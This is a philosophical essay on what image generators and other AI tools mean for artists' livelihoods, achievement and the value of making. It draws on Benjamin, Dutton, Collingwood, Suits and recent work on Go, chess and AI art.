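Recorded film sound often brought better music to audiences in small towns, since one good orchestra in Los Angeles could now be heard in every cinema in the country. The pianist who had accompanied silent films lost more than his wage. He had been improvising in front of people for three hours a night, six nights a week, which he could not easily do at home. An illustrator whose art director never calls is in the same position, because she no longer has the occasion to use her skill.

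### Benjamin on the aura

Baudelaire and Sousa did not explain very clearly why a copy that looks or sounds the same as the original should be worth less. Benjamin took up that question in *The Work of Art in the Age of Its Technological Reproducibility*, which he wrote in 1935 and 1936 in exile from Nazi Germany.

Benjamin pointed out that copying art is very old. Pupils copied to learn, masters copied to spread their work, and others copied for profit. But he argued that even a perfect copy lacks the "here and now" of the original, its existence in one place, with its own scratches and history of ownership. A copy made by hand does little harm to the original's authority, because people can denounce it as a forgery. A photograph does more harm, partly because a camera can reveal things the eye would miss, for instance by enlarging a detail. A photograph or record can also go where the original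 can't, so an art lover can see a cathedral in his study and hear a choir in his living room. The more copies people have, the less authority the original has for them.

Benjamin called what fades the aura, the authority a work has through its unique existence in one place and history. He defined it as "the unique apparition of a distance, however near it may be", and gave the example of someone resting on a summer afternoon who follows a line of mountains on the horizon and breathes their aura. A painting on a chapel wall can have the same effect, because the visitor has to go to it and it stays a little out of reach.

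He traced this authority back to ritual. A Stone Age hunter painted an elk on a cave wall as magic, and the elk's presence mattered more than whether anyone looked at it. Priests kept some Madonnas covered nearly all year. Benjamin called this the cult value of a work, and contrasted it with exhibition value, which grows as works become easier to show to more people. A portrait bust that can travel is easier to exhibit than a statue of a god that stays in its temple. Photography greatly increased exhibition value. Nineteenth-century artists reacted with the doctrine of art for art's sake, which Benjamin thought was religion in another form. Eventually, he argued, people make works in order to copy them. A photographer can print any number of pictures from one negative, so it makes no sense to ask which is the authentic one.

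Benjamin was partly glad to see reverence for genius and eternal value decline, though people often read the essay as a lament. He was a Marxist and thought this reverence had become useful to fascists. In a long note he wrote that the decay of the aura is "matched by a huge gain in the scope for play". By play he meant trying a thing many ways without any one attempt being final. A Greek sculptor had to get a statue right for all time, whereas a film can be improved until its makers are satisfied. Benjamin did not think the gain would come by itself. He expected technology to free people only after they had learned to live with it, and he noticed that microphones and cameras favoured dictators as well as film stars.

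Paul Freeman's recent work resembles this kind of play. *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production* (Heer, 2026) describes how Freeman began enlarging collages piece by piece on photocopiers in the mid-1990s and welcomed the accidents the machines introduced. In 2026 he used an image generator in a similar way at Calgary's central library, expanding a scene of giant insects section by section and keeping the odd results. Freeman enjoyed the process, but nearly 3,000 people signed a petition against the library's AI residency.

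The illustrator's night market fits Benjamin's account. She drew it for a magazine to print, so her readers never saw the unique object. The original is on her desk, with its pencil marks and coffee stain, and a generator does nothing to it. Uniqueness is also no longer much of a distinction, because a generator can produce a new picture every time. A generated night market may be unique and still have almost no history, while she spent two days on hers. If her work got its meaning from being unique, a machine substitute removes that meaning only if "unique" meant that nobody could make anything similar, which was rarely true of commissioned pictures even among human illustrators.

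### How far the comparison holds

Painters found room after 1839 because a camera can only photograph what is in front of it. Dreams and other imagined subjects, which Baudelaire wanted to protect from photography, were therefore fairly safe. From the 1880s, pictorialist photographers blurred their pictures and worked on the prints with brushes to make them look like personal visions, but they still had to start from a real person or field. Sound recording similarly needed somebody to play the music.

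Unlike a camera, an image generator doesn't need a subject in front of it. It can produce a night market that never existed, in the style of almost any painter with enough work online, so it competes with painters even in the imagined scenes and personal styles they turned to after photography. Inventing a new style also protects an artist less than it used to. A camera in the 1870s could not make new pictures with Monet's brushwork, but in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model trained on one author's books could write passages that expert readers preferred to those of skilled human imitators. A new style may now remain unique to its artist only until there are enough examples to train a model on.

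This contrast between capturing and creating can be overstated, however. A photographer in Marseille made new portraits of the same kind as the miniaturist's for a tenth of the price, and customers accepted them in place of painted ones. The camera was therefore a machine substitute for the miniaturist. This makes his trade a better guide to commercial illustration than painting as a whole, and it makes the old reply much less comforting. Heer cites a survey by the Association of Illustrators in which 46% of respondents had lost work because a client used generative AI. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, but even half that figure would be a lot, though it doesn't measure how much income they lost.

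The miniaturists could also move into photography, which needed people who understood faces, light and nervous sitters. An illustrator looking for a related trade now will find that generators have also reached design, copywriting and background music. She may do better in work that involves a physical object or a live audience, though that usually means learning a new craft.

Painting survived photography, but that does not mean individual painters could still earn a living from it. A miniaturist who was forty in 1850 would have been eighty-six when the new society of miniature painters opened its first exhibition in 1896.

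The historical record is much more encouraging about the activity itself. Photographs and records did not stop people from wanting to paint and play music. People still paint although a phone now takes a sharper likeness than any miniaturist could, and they still play chess although a computer can beat all of them. The same should be true of generative AI, because the wish to do these things never depended on machines doing them badly. This applies best to people who can paint in their spare time. The cinema pianist could still play in the evenings, but he had lost the income and the audience he was used to.

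## Difficulty, skill and achievement

After talking pictures arrived, the cinema pianist who still played in the evenings may have wondered whether playing well counted for as much as before. His doubt is about achievement, the credit a person earns by succeeding at something difficult. An illustrator can have the same doubt about her drawing of a night market, even if she enjoyed every hour of work on it, because a machine can now produce similar pictures easily.

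### The pianist's ten fingers

In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), the philosopher Denis Dutton imagined two friends, Smith and Jones, who have just heard a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*, which are very hard to play. Smith is dazzled by the pianist's speed and accuracy. Jones tells him that the pianist recorded the music at practice tempo and the engineers sped it up. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the recording sounds the same as before.

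The novelist Arthur Koestler and the philosopher Alfred Lessing argued that a work's origin makes no difference to its aesthetic merit. Koestler thought that someone who prefers an original to a copy they can't tell from it is either confused or a snob. The philosopher Denis Dutton imagined a listener, Smith, who admires a recording of Liszt and is disappointed to learn that engineers sped it up. Dutton thought Smith had good reason to be disappointed, because he believed he was hearing what a pianist had done, and part of the achievement in playing Liszt is producing the notes with ten fingers.

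The performance behind a painting is easier to forget, because viewers usually don't see the painter at work. Dutton argued that we still understand a picture or a song as someone's way of dealing with a problem. Perhaps fifty composers set Goethe's poem "Erlkönig" in the nineteenth century, and all of them had to distinguish several voices and sustain a dark mood. A listener who knows this can notice that in Schubert's setting the child cries out to his father in shrill minor ninths, and that the song moves into major keys and becomes more sinister. A piece of driftwood may be as pleasing as the song, but we don't call it witty or economical, because we use those words to credit someone with a choice.

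Dutton used this account to explain what is wrong with forgery. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom the critics had ignored, crushed his own lapis lazuli, used badger-hair brushes and worked out how to crack paint convincingly. In 1937 a leading authority on Dutch art called one of his fakes Vermeer's masterpiece. The truth came out only because another fake had reached Hermann Göring's collection, and van Meegeren, on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy, confessed that he had painted it. Dutton agreed that fooling the experts was an achievement, but a different one from Vermeer's, because van Meegeren was imitating a seventeenth-century style in the twentieth century. In his view a forger's crime against art is to misrepresent what he did. A pianist does the same thing if he announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he has carefully prepared, even if he composed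 every note, and so does someone who types a description into an image generator, tidies up the result and sells it as a drawing.

Dutton expected that if speeding up recordings became normal, listeners would admire the record company's tempo-engineering. He would not have minded, as long as he knew what he was hearing. Airbrushes, electric stage lighting and synthesisers had already changed what counts as achievement in various arts, but he thought they had not made achievement irrelevant, because people would go on asking what the artist had done.

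Dutton went further and claimed that the sounds or shapes of a work are never enjoyed on their own, "except by infants perhaps". That is hard to reconcile with the preferences that readers and listeners showed in blind comparisons. His distinction between enjoying a thing and admiring it fits the evidence better. People can enjoy a generated picture for its colours, but to admire it in his sense they need to credit someone with making it. The philosopher Kendall Walton suggested to him that the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because making it would be too easy to be impressive. Similarly, a picture of a night market that a generator makes in a minute may compete with the illustrator's for space on the page, but making it is not a comparable achievement.

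### Choosing among a machine's drafts

The position is less comfortable for an illustrator who has to use the generator herself. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argued that automation takes chances of achievement away from people who keep their jobs as well as from people who lose them. They assess an achievement by four things:

1. the value of the output;
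2. the person's causal contribution, which has to be significant and not just lucky;
3. what the person's commitment cost in effort, time, attention and stress;
4. how voluntary the work was.

These are matters of degree, and someone can score low on one and still achieve a great deal. If Mozart wrote an opera with less effort than a lesser composer needed, the opera may be no less of an achievement.

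Suppose the magazine now asks its illustrator to type descriptions of a night market into the generator and pick one of two hundred drafts. The picture may be as valuable as one she would have drawn, but her part in it is smaller. Danaher and Nyholm compare workers who maintain machines with a touring musician's road crew, who make the show possible but don't perform it. People who carry out a machine's plan are in a worse position still, as an artist would be if she copied a generated composition onto canvas by hand.

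An illustrator who directs the generator is better off than either, since she still comes up with the idea and makes the final decision. But Danaher and Nyholm think that even directors lose something when they can't follow how the machine works. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Its designers built and supervised it, but they did not think of its winning moves. Similarly, the illustrator did not decide that the noodle seller should stand with his back to the viewer, but only saw that the pose worked.

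A lottery winner causes his own wealth by buying a ticket, but nobody would say that he achieved it. An artist who finds one good draft among two hundred made by a machine is also partly lucky. But she could probably do it again tomorrow, unlike the lottery winner, which suggests that skill has a lot to do with it. Photographers who take hundreds of frames and print one also rely on both luck and judgement, and few people now deny that their best pictures are achievements. Still, a photographer has to find a subject and be there to take the picture, which an artist choosing among machine-made drafts doesn't have to do.

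Automation reduces the effort of the work almost by definition, because people usually buy machines to save effort. Danaher and Nyholm consider the reply that earlier effort counts too. A professional marathon runner may suffer less during the race than a first-timer, but she has trained for years. Likewise, an illustrator who spends an afternoon choosing among drafts relies on an eye she developed through years of drawing. This is a fair defence of people who learned to draw before image generators arrived, but a weaker one of someone who starts out choosing drafts and never has to draw.

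Danaher and Nyholm put little weight on the fourth condition. The illustrator may dislike the new arrangement and accept it only for the money, but she needed the money under the old one too. A runner forced at gunpoint to finish a marathon has still finished it. They therefore argue that automation undermines the other three conditions.

One of their remedies was to keep a human touch in automated products. They mentioned Sticks, an American furniture company that finishes every piece with hand-drawn artwork. Another was to look for achievement outside paid work, such as in sport, family projects and art. They also warned that automation might open similar gaps in these activities, and two years later anyone could generate a painting by typing a sentence.

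### Losses in one place and gains in another

Danaher and Nyholm took the word "gap" from a debate about responsibility. A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and it seems right to blame someone, but nobody is an appropriate person to blame. Another philosopher replied that achievement has no such gap, because it doesn't seem right to praise anyone if the machine did all the work, and if the illustrator's choice deserves praise, she is there to receive it. He gave the example of a birthday greeting from a long-lost friend that turns out to come from an automated calendar. You stop feeling grateful when you find out, so you aren't left with gratitude and nobody to thank. He is probably right that "gap" is the wrong word, but he accepted that workers may miss chances to achieve things, which was the illustrator's complaint.

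Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, asked whether automation leaves people with fewer achievements overall or only takes away some. He granted that some will be lost, but showing an overall loss would also require counting the gains, and he described two kinds.

He called the first "achievement spread". If software helps a rural doctor diagnose cancer as well as a specialist in New York, many more doctors save lives, though a few specialists lose their advantage. The second is an "achievement swap", in which a machine takes over one hard task and leaves time for another. An economist told Scripter that statistical software now does very difficult calculations that economists used to do, and that they spend the time building models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.

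A writer who can't draw might use a generator to finish a picture book she would otherwise have abandoned, and an illustrator might hand over her colouring and use the weeks saved to plan a graphic novel. But Scripter expected achievement to spread mainly where the automated task serves a larger aim, the rest of the job stays challenging, and one person's success takes nothing from another's. These conditions fit the writer fairly well, because for her the drawings serve the book. They fit the illustrator badly, because drawing is the skill she set out to master and she competes with other illustrators for a limited number of magazine covers.

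Scripter also imagined a technology that lets ordinary people cure any illness with a touch, and he conceded that it might leave no room for achievement in medicine. An image generator that produces a usable picture of a night market from one sentence is closer to that technology than to the diagnostic software, at least for someone who only needs one picture.

He also disagreed with Danaher and Nyholm about warehouse workers who follow a scanner's instructions from shelf to shelf. In his view, choosing the route was never much of an achievement, and picking goods at speed is as hard as ever. He argued that these workers had lost control over what they do and were now constantly monitored. He warned that managers who mistake this for a lack of achievement might respond with competitions and awards. A prize for the most corrections would likewise do little for an illustrator who corrects generated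 drafts all day.

Another view of meaningful work gives achievement a much smaller role, because you can only achieve something you can finish. The illustrator finishes her picture of a night market on Wednesday, but her practice of drawing has no end point, and after years of it she may be working to standards she could not have described when she began. On this view the picture matters because it is part of that practice, as a book on Kant matters to its author as part of doing philosophy. By contrast, someone who solves Sudoku puzzles with a fixed set of rules and techniques will eventually master them all, and can then only repeat herself.

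This explains why an artist who has just finished a good picture usually wants to start another. The accompanying claim, that a machine can only take over tasks whose steps somebody has defined in advance, no longer holds. Image generators can paint neon light on a wet street, though nobody wrote down the steps. A better reason to think the practice safe is that a machine that finishes pictures doesn't do the illustrator's learning for her. Achievement is still necessary, though, because a practice in which nobody ever got better would be as repetitive as the Sudoku, and one of the main ways she can tell that she has improved is by managing a picture she couldn't have made last year.

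### What someone can achieve with a generator

Dutton's question about what the artist has done also applies to people who work with generators. In *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, Cross applied it to Jason Allen, who won the amateur digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. He beat twenty other entrants and won $300, and many people were furious. Some accused him of what Dutton called misrepresenting an achievement. Allen had broken no rules and had signed the work "Jason M Allen via Midjourney", though the judges could not tell from this how he had made it. They later said they would have given him the prize anyway.

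Allen spent hours refining his prompt, edited the result and had a shop print it on canvas, so he did contribute to the work. Cross thought people were angry partly because they judged Allen by the finished picture and asked how much of it was to his credit. Cross called this way of judging the production paradigm. By that standard, someone who uses a generator will usually look worse than someone who paints, because the machine does so much of the work.

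He contrasted it with an exploration paradigm, in which artists use a generator to find out how it represents the world. The images then serve mainly as a record of the search, as photographs do for performance art. For *Critically Extant* (2022), Sofia Crespo generated pictures of endangered and extinct species. Her Taurus gudgeon, a small freshwater fish from Turkey, doesn't look like a fish, because the web contains almost no pictures of it for a model to learn from. Mario Klingemann trained his own system on thousands of portraits from the seventeenth to the nineteenth centuries, and his installation *Memories of Passersby I* produces new faces that make the old conventions of portraiture easy to see.

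Crespo's work does well on Danaher and Nyholm's conditions. She arrived at the gudgeon deliberately, choosing creatures that people rarely photograph and knowing roughly what effect their absence would have. But this kind of achievement depends on the machine's faults or peculiarities, and a better generator may one day draw a perfect gudgeon. Cross himself expected the oddities of AI images to disappear as the systems improved. Such an achievement also won't satisfy someone whose ambition was to be good at drawing fish.

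### The sprinter and the fighter jet

The illustrator whose magazine still wants her own drawing has a simpler worry, that the generator lowers her achievement merely by existing. Cars have been able to outrun sprinters for more than a century, and people don't think less of sprinters for it. Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, makes the same point about Usain Bolt, whose speed is a great achievement for a human and for whom a fighter jet is the wrong comparison. Climbing Everest is also still an achievement, although taking a helicopter to the top would not be.

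Under Danaher and Nyholm's third condition, nobody earns extra credit by making a task harder for no good reason. Whether this counts against spending two days on a drawing when a generator needs a minute depends on what the achievement was. If it was getting a picture of a night market into the magazine by Thursday, two days of drawing is now a slow way to do it. If it was drawing a night market, the generator is not a quicker way, because typing a description of one is not drawing it. Climbers accept obstacles of this sort on purpose, and so do many people who make things for the sake of making them.

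Before image generators, an illustrator could take credit both for drawing a picture and for supplying something few other people could. She can still take credit for the drawing, but supplying the picture is a smaller achievement now that many more people can do it. Her own work has not changed, and it is not irrational for her to mind the loss.

An artist can also lose the claim to being first. Dutton quotes the music theorist Leonard Meyer, who argued that a later composer could write in Beethoven's late style but could not repeat his achievement, because the new work would only be imitation. Suppose our illustrator spends a winter working out how to draw rain as gaps in the ink, then learns that a generator was producing pictures like that the year before. She had never seen them, so they don't change how much effort or skill her work took. But she can no longer say she was the first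 to draw rain this way. Human rivals could always find a technique first, but there were not many of them and they worked slowly.

Karlan thinks scientists face a sharper version of this problem. Before DeepMind's AlphaFold program, predicting the shape of a folded protein took skill and ingenuity. Learning to do it by hand may still be an achievement, but universities paid people to do it because biologists needed the answers. Karlan expects the skill to become something like a game that people could play for its own sake, but that the scientific establishment would probably not support.

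Karlan is less worried about whether humans remain the best. If only five people in the universe played Go, all of them badly, being the best of the five would be worth very little. If two superb players met repeatedly and one always won by a hair, nearly all the value would lie in the games rather than the ranking. He concludes that when a machine takes the top rank, the loss is real but small. He also doubts that AlphaGo achieves anything when it wins, since playing Go isn't difficult for it. Some people feel that thinking is a special case because only humans used to be able to do it at this level. Karlan replies that our abilities are worth developing because they are central to human life, and that they would still be worth developing if we met aliens who had them too.

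This argument is convincing about how much value is at stake, but it may not help someone whose main reason for practising was to be the best. Most illustrators don't practise mainly for that reason, and machines affect them more by making their achievements harder to recognise. Smith didn't know he needed to ask how the recording was made, but anyone who sees an impressive picture online now has reason to ask how it was made. The illustrator may have to show her sketches to get credit for work she has always done. How much that matters to her depends partly on how much audiences care about who made a work, which researchers have tested.

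### Go and chess after the machines

Board game players have lived with superhuman machines for longer than artists have. Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go player with eighteen world titles, lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016. When he retired in November 2019, he told reporters that he had realised he was "not at the top even if I become the number one" and that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving professional Go in Korea, so his retirement isn't clear evidence of AI's effect.

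Even taken at face value, Lee's reason applies to very few people. Almost every other Go player had always played knowing there was somebody they could not beat, and for many years that was Lee. He lost the chance to be the strongest player, human or machine, which hardly anyone else had ever had.

Professional Go players as a group got better after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Players might simply have memorised the machine's openings, so the researchers separated moves 1 to 20 from moves 21 to 60. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game contains, so memorising would do little for the later moves. Shin and colleagues concluded that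 players were making better decisions of their own, and that new moves were part of the reason.

Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, said in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the result delighted him. The result also supports Karlan's reply to the fear that AI training will make skills too easy to count as achievements. Karlan argues that as long as players are well short of human limits, better teaching lets the best of them go further, and what used to be impressive becomes ordinary. Gymnastics vaults that were impressive in the 1940s, for example, are ordinary now.

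Players who value a personal style might not regard this improvement as pure gain, because a professional can now get measurably better by playing more like a machine. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), scored players by how far their moves fell short of a program's. It checked this measure on nearly a million moves from professional matches, where winners had an average gap of 3.43 and losers 3.88. The difference is small for any single move but consistent, so the measure does track good play.

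Machines have been ahead in chess since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By 2023, according to Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?*, the world's strongest player, Magnus Carlsen, had no practical chance against Stockfish, a free program that runs on a phone. Losing to a computer is now so normal that it no longer embarrasses anyone. The economist and chess grandmaster Kenneth Rogoff (2018) found that year's world championship between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana as exciting as any great football match.

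Ordinary players have also kept playing chess. Karlan cites a 2020 report of record registrations at Chess.com, the largest chess website, which passed 100 million members at the end of 2022. Not every account belongs to an active player, and the boom owed a great deal to lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. But it happened more than twenty years after Deep Blue, when any new player could have had a program on their phone that would beat them. Chess also adapted to the programs. Players took new openings from them, and very fast games became more popular, partly because top players drew so many slow ones.

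Superhuman machines have not made chess or Go pointless for the people who play them, and Lee's despair looks like the exception. It is less clear how far this applies to art, because games have rules, opponents and a score.

Chess tournaments forbid players to consult programs during a game, so the best human players compete only with each other, and they can go on doing so however good the programs become. Illustration has no such rule, so a generated picture of a night market can compete with a drawn one for the same page. The Colorado State Fair's art competition had judges, but its rules didn't stop Jason Allen from entering a generated image.

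Beating a particular person is part of what a chess player achieves. A program can provide moves, but it can't replace a rival who has beaten the player three years in a row. Spectators also care about the players, and nobody needs the finished game for anything else, whereas a magazine needs the picture it commissions. An illustrator's position is much closer to a chess player's when people come to watch her work than when she sends in a file.

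But the score also lets everyone agree that the machine is better, and that agreement was what hurt Lee. Pictures have no such score. Blind comparisons can show which of two pictures more people prefer, but no result would establish that a generator is better than every living illustrator. Artists are therefore less likely to be hurt in the way Lee was, and more likely to lose work.

Online chess comes closest to the illustrator's situation, because players can't see whether their opponent is copying a program's moves. Chess sites look for people who do this and close their accounts, and honest players support this because they came to play other people. A magazine's art director has no such reason to exclude image generators, since she wants a picture and never agreed to any rules about how to get one.

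## Making as an end in itself

A magazine's art director has no reason to insist on hand drawing, but an illustrator can still insist on it for herself. Her friends will probably encourage her to, saying that the point of art was always the making and what it does to the maker, and that no image generator can take that away. This is the most common answer to the worry, and it rests entirely on process value, so anyone who gives it has to explain why making is valuable. Morris's explanation was that making gives pleasure, but plenty of artists are miserable for weeks over a piece of work and still think it was worth doing.

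### Collingwood's blacksmith

The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood, in *The Principles of Art* (1938), thought that most people confused art with craft. By craft he meant the power to produce a result that the maker has already worked out, by deliberate and controlled steps. A blacksmith knows what a horseshoe should look like before he lights the forge, and he shapes a piece of iron until it matches his plan. The plan has to be precise. Collingwood denied that someone who sets out to build a table "between two and three feet high" is a craftsman. He listed six marks of craft, including the separation of planning from execution and of raw material from finished product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* explains that no single mark is essential, but the fewer an activity has, the less sense it makes to call it craft.

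Collingwood looked for these marks of craft in poetry and couldn't find them. A poet out for a walk may think of a few lines and change them until he likes them, without any specification to meet. He has no raw material either. Ben Jonson did not write a hymn by first choosing its words, with "thy" five times and "to" four times, and then arranging them. Collingwood also rejected the idea that the poet's raw material is a feeling, because by that reasoning a blacksmith could make horseshoes out of his desire to pay the rent.

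Collingwood thought a poet finds out what he feels by putting it into words. The feeling starts as a vague disturbance, and expressing it also brings some relief. Saying "I am angry" doesn't do this, because it only groups the feeling with other people's anger. The poet wants to get clear about this particular anger, and Collingwood wrote that "nothing will serve as a substitute," not even getting clear about a similar one.

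This shows fairly clearly what a machine can replace. If a client can say beforehand what result she wants, any way of producing it will do, and a generator may be the cheapest. Nobody can order an expression this way, because the person placing the order doesn't yet know what to ask for. Suppose the illustrator, while drawing her night market, keeps making the stalls too bright and the street too dark, and eventually realises that what she remembers about such places is standing outside the light. The art director hadn't asked for that, and the illustrator didn't know it before she started drawing. If a generator had made the picture, the magazine would still have had its night market, but she would not have found this out.

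The distinction doesn't sort jobs into safe and unsafe ones. Collingwood said that a jar made to order could also be a work of art. He suspected that artists can make only trifling works without a plan, like the little dancing man that takes shape under a sculptor's fingers as he plays with clay. He thought the greatest works probably always involve some planning, and therefore some craft. So a generator can take over part of almost any serious work, and the harm depends on which part. The illustrator made her discovery while arranging the lights, so she would lose it if she let software compose the scene.

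Collingwood's theory also supports drawing by hand less than it seems to. He held that someone who understands a poem expresses her own emotions in the poet's words, and he was willing to call such a reader an artist. By that standard, a person scrolling through two hundred generated images of night markets might stop at one and recognise exactly what she had been feeling. Collingwood could still say that she had not solved the problem of expressing it herself, which for him was the only difference between a poet and a reader. But many people would be glad to have the feeling made clear, however it happened. The theory shows that nobody else can find out for her what she feels, but not that she has to find it out by drawing.

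### Choices and friction

Artists who have never read Collingwood often describe their work much as he did. The multimedia artist Talia Barnes writes in Persuasion that artists explore a loose vision instead of carrying out a finished one, and find out what works by deciding where each brushstroke goes.

In a New Yorker essay of August 2024, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that art results from a great many choices. A writer makes roughly one per word, so a story of ten thousand words contains about ten thousand choices, while a prompt of a hundred words contains about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging the choices of earlier writers or by imitating one of them. Chiang allowed for exceptions such as the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at the twenty he exhibited.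 But Chiang thought that companies had little interest in such users, because the companies were selling a lot of output for very little input.

Chiang was arguing about whether the output is art, but his point also matters to the person making it. An illustrator spends most of her day making choices, and a tool that makes them for her leaves her with less to do.

In *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026), an invented character called the Enthusiast replies that a designer working seriously with these tools rejects, revises and prompts again. Some choices also matter more than others. Deciding where to put the only lamp in a picture matters more than placing the five-hundredth raindrop, so the number of choices a designer makes is a poor measure of how much of the picture is hers.

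Since then, developers have increasingly built programs that let an artist guide the output with a rough sketch or combine and refine alternatives, so a patient user can make thousands of choices. Agents like those in the Remote Labor Index instead take a client's brief and return finished files without a person making any choices in between. Chiang's count of choices still applies to someone who types one prompt, but the software no longer requires people to work that way. How many choices a person makes now depends on her patience and on the deadline that most commissions set.

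Saharan and colleagues, who work in design, scientific illustration and teaching, worry more about what happens to people who never make the small choices. They call the resistance of the work itself "friction." A designer sketching a layout commits to a line, sees that it doesn't work, redraws it, and learns something about the problem. After enough of these failures, she can tell which lines work. Saharan and colleagues call this ability judgment, meaning a largely unspoken sense of what a piece of work needs when no rule can settle it. A designer who uses a generator instead gets a range of finished layouts at once. She may see more options, but she doesn't learn to tell which ones are good.

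Their Enthusiast answers that prompting has friction too, since a wrong result forces you to work out what you meant. The Skeptic replies that only some friction teaches you about the work, and the rest just teaches you to manage the system. You also think in words when you prompt, whereas someone sketching thinks in marks, the medium of the picture. *Material for Thought* (2026) takes the Enthusiast's side. It describes generative AI as a material that tends to produce finished, bland results, and it treats the effort of pushing against the blandness as the creative work. This seems right for people who can already see that a result is bland. A beginner may not see it, and Saharan and colleagues would say she needs years of sketching first.

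The evidence for their view is still thin. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments. McGuire and colleagues (2024) found that people were less creative when they revised an AI draft than when they wrote on their own, unless they worked with the AI as co-creators. In another experiment, people who saw AI images early tended to fixate on the first plausible idea. Both results concern the quality of people's ideas while they used the tools. We don't know whether someone who uses a generator for ten years ends up with worse judgment than someone who draws for ten years, because nobody has had image generators for that long.

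In *Towards A Diffractive Analysis of Prompt-Based Generative AI* (2024), a small study of artists trying the tools of the time, a participant called Georgia said of prompting, "It didn't give me the feeling of creating work that I usually get." She thought this was because something else was driving the work. Tools that gave her more control might have restored that feeling, but better pictures wouldn't have.

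### The writer as the product

In *The Hidden Cost of AI Art* (2026), a talk he first gave to his readers in late 2025, the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson tried to work out why AI art disgusted him. He disliked its use of resources and the way companies had trained it on artists' work, but decided that he would still object if they fixed both. He wasn't against machines replacing people in general, since he was happy to drive through tunnels that steam drills had dug. He couldn't complain that the writing was bad either, because in a blind test run by another novelist, he had failed to tell a passage by Robin Hobb, a fantasy writer he admires, from one by an AI.

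The novelist Brandon Sanderson argues from his own unsold novels that the most important change art makes is to the artist. He began the first at nineteen, writing longhand in big notebooks in Korea, and knew it wouldn't sell. By his account it was one part *Dune*, one part *Les Misérables* and one part *The Wheel of Time*, and it was awful. He wrote four more before *Elantris*, the book in which he thinks he became the author he is now. He assumes that anyone in his audience could now get a better novel than his first out of a language model, but having that novel would not have taught him to write. He called a finished book "a receipt", proof that somebody did the work to learn.

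Brandon Sanderson says his first five novels were meant to turn him into someone who could create great art. This is a good reason for a beginner not to generate her early novels with AI, but it is less clear that it treats making as an end in itself, because his practice had a goal, which he reached. Plenty of people have written five bad novels and never gone on to write a book like *Elantris*. They changed too, but it is harder to say what the change was for if nobody ever wanted what they had learned to make. Growth also isn't unique to art. Raising children or keeping a café open through a bad winter will change a person at least as much, so someone who chooses novels must care about them for some other reason.

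The computer scientist Cal Newport likes Sanderson's explanation but prefers his own, that art transmits a complicated state of mind from one person to another. On a writers' forum, in a discussion of Sanderson's talk, one member thought the main purpose of art was to communicate with an audience and move it. Another suggested a compromise, that the creator is the first audience.

Sanderson also said that AI art products steal the opportunity for growth. Someone who keeps writing still has that opportunity, so the danger must come from people with power over the writer. Barnes makes this point better. She expects employers to require the shortcut to compete, and teachers to require it to prepare students for those employers. Sanderson's remedy is for everyone to say no, but that is harder for a junior designer or a fifteen-year-old than for a bestselling novelist.

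### Choosing the slow way

An artist can prefer the slow way without expecting it to improve her. The philosopher Bernard Suits explained such preferences in *The Grasshopper* (1978). The Marginalian, in *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), quotes his shortest definition, that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his longer definition, a player pursues a result under rules that forbid more efficient ways of reaching it, and accepts those rules just because they make the activity possible. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* gives the example of a basketball team that drops the ball through the hoop from a ladder, which would score many points but wouldn't be playing basketball.

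Suits imagined a Utopia in which machines supply everything instantly. In the version that the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) describes, you only have to think of a house and the machines build it. Someone who loved carpentry would probably go on building houses by hand. But Suits thought the carpenter would now be playing a game, because he could have had the house without the work.

The same thing may have happened to illustration. In 2015, drawing was the ordinary way to get a picture of an imaginary night market. If the illustrator draws one for herself today, with the same pencil and strokes, she is turning down a faster method, so by Suits's definition she is playing a game. This holds only if she wants the picture, since using a generator is not a faster way of drawing. Most artists probably want both the picture and the drawing, which may be why generators make them uneasy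 but they keep drawing.

Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, explains how people can care about obstacles they set for themselves. Some people play to win, or for what winning brings, such as money or honour. Others take up the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle, which he calls striving play. He and his wife once took up racquetball and were evenly matched. If a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, he could sensibly have refused, because he would have won more but enjoyed the games less. During a game, though, he had to try his hardest to beat her, or there would have been no struggle to enjoy.

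Nguyen thinks the struggle has its own beauty. A spectator can see that a chess move is elegant, but only the player knows what it was like to find it when her abilities were just about equal to the problem. The rules determine what kind of struggle it is. Rock climbers don't pull themselves up on the rope, because that would make most climbs the same dull haul, so they have to search the rock for small ripples and pockets. Artists impose restrictions for similar reasons. A printmaker who limits herself to two colours has to look harder at shapes, and adding a third would spoil what she was doing, even though it would be easy.

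### When even the practice has a shortcut

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended Suits's thought experiment in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what people would live for if technology could do everything practical for them. He distinguishes a world where machines have made paid work unnecessary from one where they have also made most other effort unnecessary. In the milder case, people who stop working can still exercise, study and learn to paint. In the extreme case, a pill makes you fit without exercise, and perhaps a procedure gives you a painter's skill without practice.

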